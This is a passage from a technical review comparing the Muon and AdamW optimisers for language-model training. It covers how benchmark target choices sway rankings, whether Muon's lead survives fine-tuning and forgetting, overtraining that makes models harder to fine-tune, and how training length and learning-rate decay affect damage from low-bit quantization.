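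| 2.70 | 24% | 6.9 billion | 0.34× |
| 2.53 | 16% | 20 billion | 1× |
| 2.35 | 8% | 137 billion | 7× |
| 2.25 | 3.5% | 1.4 trillion | 68× |

Lowering the target from 2.53 to 2.35 moves the comparison from the compute-optimal training length to seven times that length, where a different optimiser may perform best.

The latest AlgoPerf results depend heavily on the target. Kasimbeg and colleagues tested 13 entries on nine tasks, and each entry had to use the same hyperparameters throughout. For each task, they compared the time each entry took to reach the target with the fastest entry's time. An entry that did not reach the target within the time limit got no credit for that task.

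Schedule-Free AdamW came first and the best Muon entry came sixth. When the researchers made every target 12% easier, Muon moved to first, partly because it had narrowly missed some of the original targets and so received no credit for those tasks. Easier targets also end the comparison earlier in training, by amounts that vary widely between tasks. With targets 10% easier, NAdamW needed 75% of its original time on the language task but only 5% on predicting ad clicks.

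The target on the language task was a perplexity of 22.3. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a 12% higher perplexity means a loss only 0.11 nats higher. If the times to reach the easier targets came from the same runs, they are also biased, because the learning rate had not finished decaying when the runs reached those targets.

The names of the entries can also be misleading. The runner-up was called AdEMAMix, but its slow average of past gradients was set to phase in over 500,000 steps. The tasks lasted between 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the entry was effectively AdamW. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth, although it did well on the language task.

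Track 3 of modded-nanogpt, a public contest in training a small language model, fixes the model and the data and counts the steps needed to reach a loss of about 3.28. Wen and colleagues report these results:

| Optimiser | Steps | Average loss reached |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, single run | 5,625 | 3.2790 |
| Adam with Hyperball | 4,875 | 3.2741 |
| Muon, tuned | 3,325 | 3.2790 |
| Muon with Hyperball | 3,325 | 3.2782 |
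| A variant of SOAP with Hyperball | 3,125 | 3.2780 |

Muon appears to be 1.7 times as fast as AdamW, but the AdamW result comes from a single run. When both optimisers use Hyperball, the ratio falls to about 1.5, and even that overstates the difference because Adam also reaches a slightly lower loss. The contest measures speed in steps, so Muon's extra time per step does not affect the ranking.

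The target puts these runs close to the compute-optimal length. Dang and colleagues used the same set-up with about 1.7 billion tokens, or 20 for each of the 85 million parameters in the hidden matrices. With batches of about half a million tokens, that is roughly as many steps as the tuned Muon run took (3,325). The contest is therefore weak evidence about which optimiser would be best for a small model trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter.

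### What to check in a speed-up claim

Before applying a published speed-up to another training run, a reader should check:

- whether the experimenters tuned the baseline as thoroughly as the new optimiser, including its weight decay
- how they chose the settings for larger models, and whether they tested values on either side
- how many tokens per parameter they used, and whether they measured the gain at more than one length with the learning-rate decay finished each time
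- whether their batch size, relative to the training length, resembles that of the planned run
- whether the gain is in tokens, steps or seconds, and on what hardware and software if it is in seconds
- whether a slightly higher or lower target loss would change the winner
- whether the gap is larger than the variation between random seeds

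## Whether rankings survive fine-tuning

The rankings so far rest mainly on pretraining loss, but developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, training it further on a much smaller collection of text, such as instructions with good answers. Fine-tuning can damage what the model already knew, an effect called forgetting. The optimiser with the lower pretraining loss could therefore produce the worse finished model. Two sets of experiments from late 2026 gave conflicting results on whether this happens with Muon.

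### A reversal between Muon and AdamW

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports results from nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. The models had 30 to 600 million parameters and were pretrained on 150 million to 154 billion tokens of web text. Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every model size and training length.

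Each fine-tuning run used 20 million tokens from one of four datasets: Alpaca (instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MusicPile (music) and StackMathQA (mathematics questions from the Stack Exchange websites). The researchers measured learning by the loss on held-out text from the fine-tuning dataset, and forgetting by the loss on held-out pretraining text. With a higher fine-tuning learning rate, the model learns more, up to a point, but also forgets more, so they tried a wide range of rates and, for each pretrained model, drew a curve through the best combinations of the two losses.

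Muon had the better curve after short pretraining, but AdamW did after long pretraining. The table gives the shortest training length, in tokens per parameter, at which AdamW was ahead.

| Parameters | Alpaca | GSM8K | MusicPile | StackMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
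| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

On StackMathQA, the crossover fell from 16 times to half the Chinchilla-optimal length. Li and colleagues suggest two causes. At 40 tokens per parameter, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrank as the models grew, and Muon models forgot more and more relative to AdamW models that had learned the same amount.

The fall is smaller when measured in total tokens. On StackMathQA, the crossover came after 9.6 billion tokens for the smallest model, 6 billion for the largest, and 4 to 6 billion for the others. Every run used batches of about a million tokens, so the crossover came after roughly 4,000 to 9,000 steps. The number of steps may therefore matter more than the ratio of tokens to parameters. The shortest run had about 140 steps, and Khona and colleagues found that Muon handles large batches better than AdamW, which may have helped Muon in the short runs.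 Li and colleagues also kept weight decay at 0.1 in every run, although the best value falls as training gets longer.

The reversal survived several checks. It still appeared when the researchers chose the pretraining learning rate that gave the best results after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss. They also tried mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data and penalising changes to weights that mattered for pretraining. Both methods reduced forgetting and sometimes delayed the crossover, but AdamW still led after long pretraining in almost every case. The researchers fine-tuned the Muon models with both Muon and AdamW and used the best results from each, so a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers cannot explain the reversal.

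### The margin-to-spread ratio

Li and colleagues try to explain the reversal by how firmly a model prefers the correct answer. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. For each prediction, they calculate

margin-to-spread ratio = (correct logit − average wrong logit) / standard deviation of wrong logits

If the correct logit is 10 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 4. If the standard deviation is 4, the ratio is 2, and some wrong answers are probably close to the correct one.

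Suppose that fine-tuning acts like random noise with standard deviation σ on every logit. If ρ is the ratio and κ the spread of the wrong logits, the expected share of wrong answers that stay below the correct one is at least

ρ² / (ρ² + 1 + 2σ²/κ²)

When the noise is as large as the spread, this guarantees 84% for a ratio of 4 and 57% for a ratio of 2. The guarantee is weak because a single wrong answer above the correct one causes a mistake.

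Their theorem concerns a much simpler model, a square matrix W of width d that stores N facts. Each fact pairs a random key with a random value, and the number of facts per dimension, γ = N/d, stands in for training length. The theorem compares one step of gradient descent with one step of Muon, both starting from W = 0. For large d and γ, the ratios are approximately

gradient descent: √(d/γ) × (1 − 1/γ)

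Muon: (8/3π) × √(d/γ) × (1 − 1/(10γ))

Dividing the first by the second gives

(3π/8) × (1 − 9/(10γ))

This rises with γ towards 3π/8, or about 1.18. In numerical tests, gradient descent overtook Muon at about five facts per dimension.

For weights of a fixed overall size, the average margin is largest when W points along the gradient, as it does after a step of gradient descent. Muon changes the gradient's singular values, which lowers the average margin. With few facts, Muon's smaller spread makes up for this, but the difference in spread disappears as γ grows.

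The theorem does not cover AdamW. From a zero start, AdamW's first step uses little more than the sign of each gradient entry, and in the tests its ratio was still 7% below Muon's at the largest γ. The theorem also covers only one step, although gradient descent still overtook Muon in simulations of 10,000 steps.

In the language models, the ratio followed the expected pattern: it was higher for Muon after short pretraining and higher for AdamW after long pretraining. But another of Li and colleagues' tests fits less well. When they added random noise to the weights, Muon's loss rose more than AdamW's at every training length, even where Muon had the higher ratio. A simpler explanation is that Muon models are always more fragile, and their lower pretraining loss makes up for this only in short runs.

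### Muon ahead at 1.2 billion parameters

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, found the opposite in larger models. They pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 24 and 193 billion tokens (Chinchilla ratios of 1 and 8), then fine-tuned them on Tulu 3, a broad mixture of instruction-following tasks. They tested the fine-tuned models on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming, knowledge and reasoning. The scores are percentages averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

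| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | GSM8K, 1× | Six-benchmark average, 1× | GSM8K, 8× | Six-benchmark average, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, then AdamW | 16.7 | 15.8 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| AdamW, then Muon | 20.7 | 17.2 | 26.4 | 21.9 |
| Muon, then AdamW | 17.7 | 17.0 | 30.8 | 24.7 |
| Muon, then Muon | 20.1 | 18.8 | 33.8 | 27.6 |

Using Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning beat using AdamW for both by an average of 3.0 points at 1× pretraining length and 5.6 points at 8×, so Muon's advantage grew with longer pretraining. Its lead also persisted after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the 8× model pretrained with Muon scored about 11% with either optimiser used for reinforcement learning, while the 8× model pretrained with AdamW scored about 8%.

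Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether changing optimisers between stages does harm. They varied the share of Muon updates in pretraining and in fine-tuning, using seven values for each. They split each average score into an effect of pretraining, an effect of fine-tuning, and a remainder that would show any benefit from matching the two. At 1×, the remainder was only −0.2 points when using AdamW in both stages and +0.2 when using Muon in both. They conclude that developers can choose the two optimisers largely independently.

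The 8× results support this conclusion less well. Fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW added 2.9 points for the model pretrained with Muon, but nothing for the one pretrained with AdamW. The same calculation on the four 8× scores gives a remainder of about 0.75 points in favour of matching, compared with 0.1 at 1×. Matching may therefore matter more after longer pretraining, although only one model was pretrained with each optimiser at each length.

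Earlier experiments had found clearer harm from switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which had been pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics problems. It scored 61.7% on GSM8K after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. The gap vanished with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small additions to them. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the broad Tulu 3 mixture, Muon was slightly ahead on GSM8K, 52.3% to 50.4%. Switching may therefore do more harm when the fine-tuning data are narrow.

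Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, also found that using the same optimiser for pretraining and fine-tuning reduced forgetting. They compared using Muon for both stages with using AdamW for both, on a small GPT-2 model. Muon balanced learning and forgetting much better on instructions and slightly better on code, but slightly worse on mathematics. Before fine-tuning, the Muon model's loss on the mathematics data had been 0.31 nats lower than the AdamW model's.

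Liu and colleagues suspect that models trained with Muon memorise examples before learning the patterns in them, which would be a disadvantage on small datasets. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of normal text and shuffled text, whose random word order a model can only memorise. Models trained with Muon recalled the next token in 65.0% of the shuffled passages, compared with 55.8% for AdamW, but on normal text AdamW was slightly ahead, at 90.1% to 88.9%.

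### Why the two results differ

If the trend that Li and colleagues found continued to 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW should have been ahead at 8× and probably at 1×. However, Li and colleagues counted any loss of performance on web text against a model, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared benchmark scores, which fall only if the model forgets something the benchmarks test. A model could therefore do worse on the first measure and better on the second.

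The fine-tuning data also differed. Li and colleagues used small datasets on single subjects, while Zhao and colleagues used a broad mixture that probably protected more of the models' general abilities. But the two groups seem to disagree about forgetting itself. In Zhao and colleagues' 1× experiments, models pretrained with more Muon updates forgot less on average. They measured this at one fixed learning rate, so the models may have learned different amounts, and the comparison is not exact.

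A weak AdamW baseline could explain part of Muon's lead at 1.2 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues report a pretraining loss of 2.801 nats for AdamW at 8× and 2.738 for Muon. Under Wen and colleagues' AdamW formula, this gap corresponds to a token multiplier of about 4, but Wen and colleagues measured only about 1.1 at this size. The cause of the difference is unclear, since Zhao and colleagues took their AdamW settings from that study. Muon therefore began fine-tuning with an unusually large lead in pretraining loss.

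The most direct test would be to measure the learning and forgetting curves of the 1.2-billion-parameter models on the four narrow datasets. If AdamW had the better curves, the measures and the fine-tuning data would explain most of the disagreement. If Muon did, the cause would have to be model size or how each group pretrained its models. The test would also need several pretraining runs per optimiser and an AdamW baseline closer to the one Wen and colleagues reported. For now, the results of Zhao and colleagues are the better guide for developers of general-purpose assistants, because their models and fine-tuning data are closer to normal practice.

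### Harder fine-tuning after long pretraining

Long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune even when the optimiser stays the same. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

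The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 125 times the Chinchilla-optimal length. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those models had far fewer training tokens per parameter.

The checkpoints came from a single run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To separate the effect of longer training from that of a lower learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to the models trained on more tokens, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. Tuning the fine-tuning rate for each model removed the decline on some tasks but not on others.

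They explain the growing sensitivity with a two-layer linear network that learns features in order of strength, strongest first. Each new feature improves the network but also gives noise another way to do damage. If the network has width d and each weight receives noise of variance s², learning a feature of strength a changes the noisy network's loss by at least

a × (2ds² − a)

A feature weaker than 2ds² makes the noisy network worse. Because the network learns its weakest features last, further training eventually does more harm than good.

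Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem mainly to learning-rate decay. In ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, the steepest curvature of the loss tends to rise to about 2/η, so a lower learning rate allows a sharper minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, both sharpness and forgetting jumped when the learning rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this timing does not prove that the decay caused the forgetting.

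Some of the damage is avoidable. Rofin and colleagues found that, among models fine-tuned to the same training loss, those fine-tuned with a lower learning rate forgot less. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that moving gradually from pretraining text to instructions, or mixing in some pretraining text throughout, reduced the decline in OLMo-1B.

### Compression after training

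*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports that storing weights in fewer bits does less harm to models trained on few tokens for their size, which is the sense of "undertrained" in the title. The evidence came from more than 1,500 compressed checkpoints of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 206 billion tokens. The fitted increase in loss was

0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

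where P is the number of bits per weight. By this formula, training on ten times as many tokens makes the damage more than three times as large. *Train Large, Then Compress*, by contrast, had found about the same damage at every stage of pretraining.

The formula relies on intermediate checkpoints, so it mixes the effect of training length with that of the learning rate. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) separated the two effects. In SmolLM3, the damage from 4-bit compression stayed fairly level over about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply as the rate fell. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate, added a cooldown after various lengths between about 10 and 100 billion tokens, and found similar damage each time. With cosine decay, the damage grew with training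 length, so the earlier finding depends partly on the schedule.

Compression can also change which training method is best. At full precision, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues got a lower loss from decaying the learning rate than from averaging checkpoints of a run at a constant rate. After compression to 3 bits, the averaged model had the lower loss. A developer who plans to compress a model should therefore compare optimisers after both learning-rate decay and compression. Muon could lose some of its advantage in such a test, because Li and colleagues found that models trained with it were more sensitive to random noise in the weights. Rounding errors are not random noise, however, so this finding may not carry over to compression.
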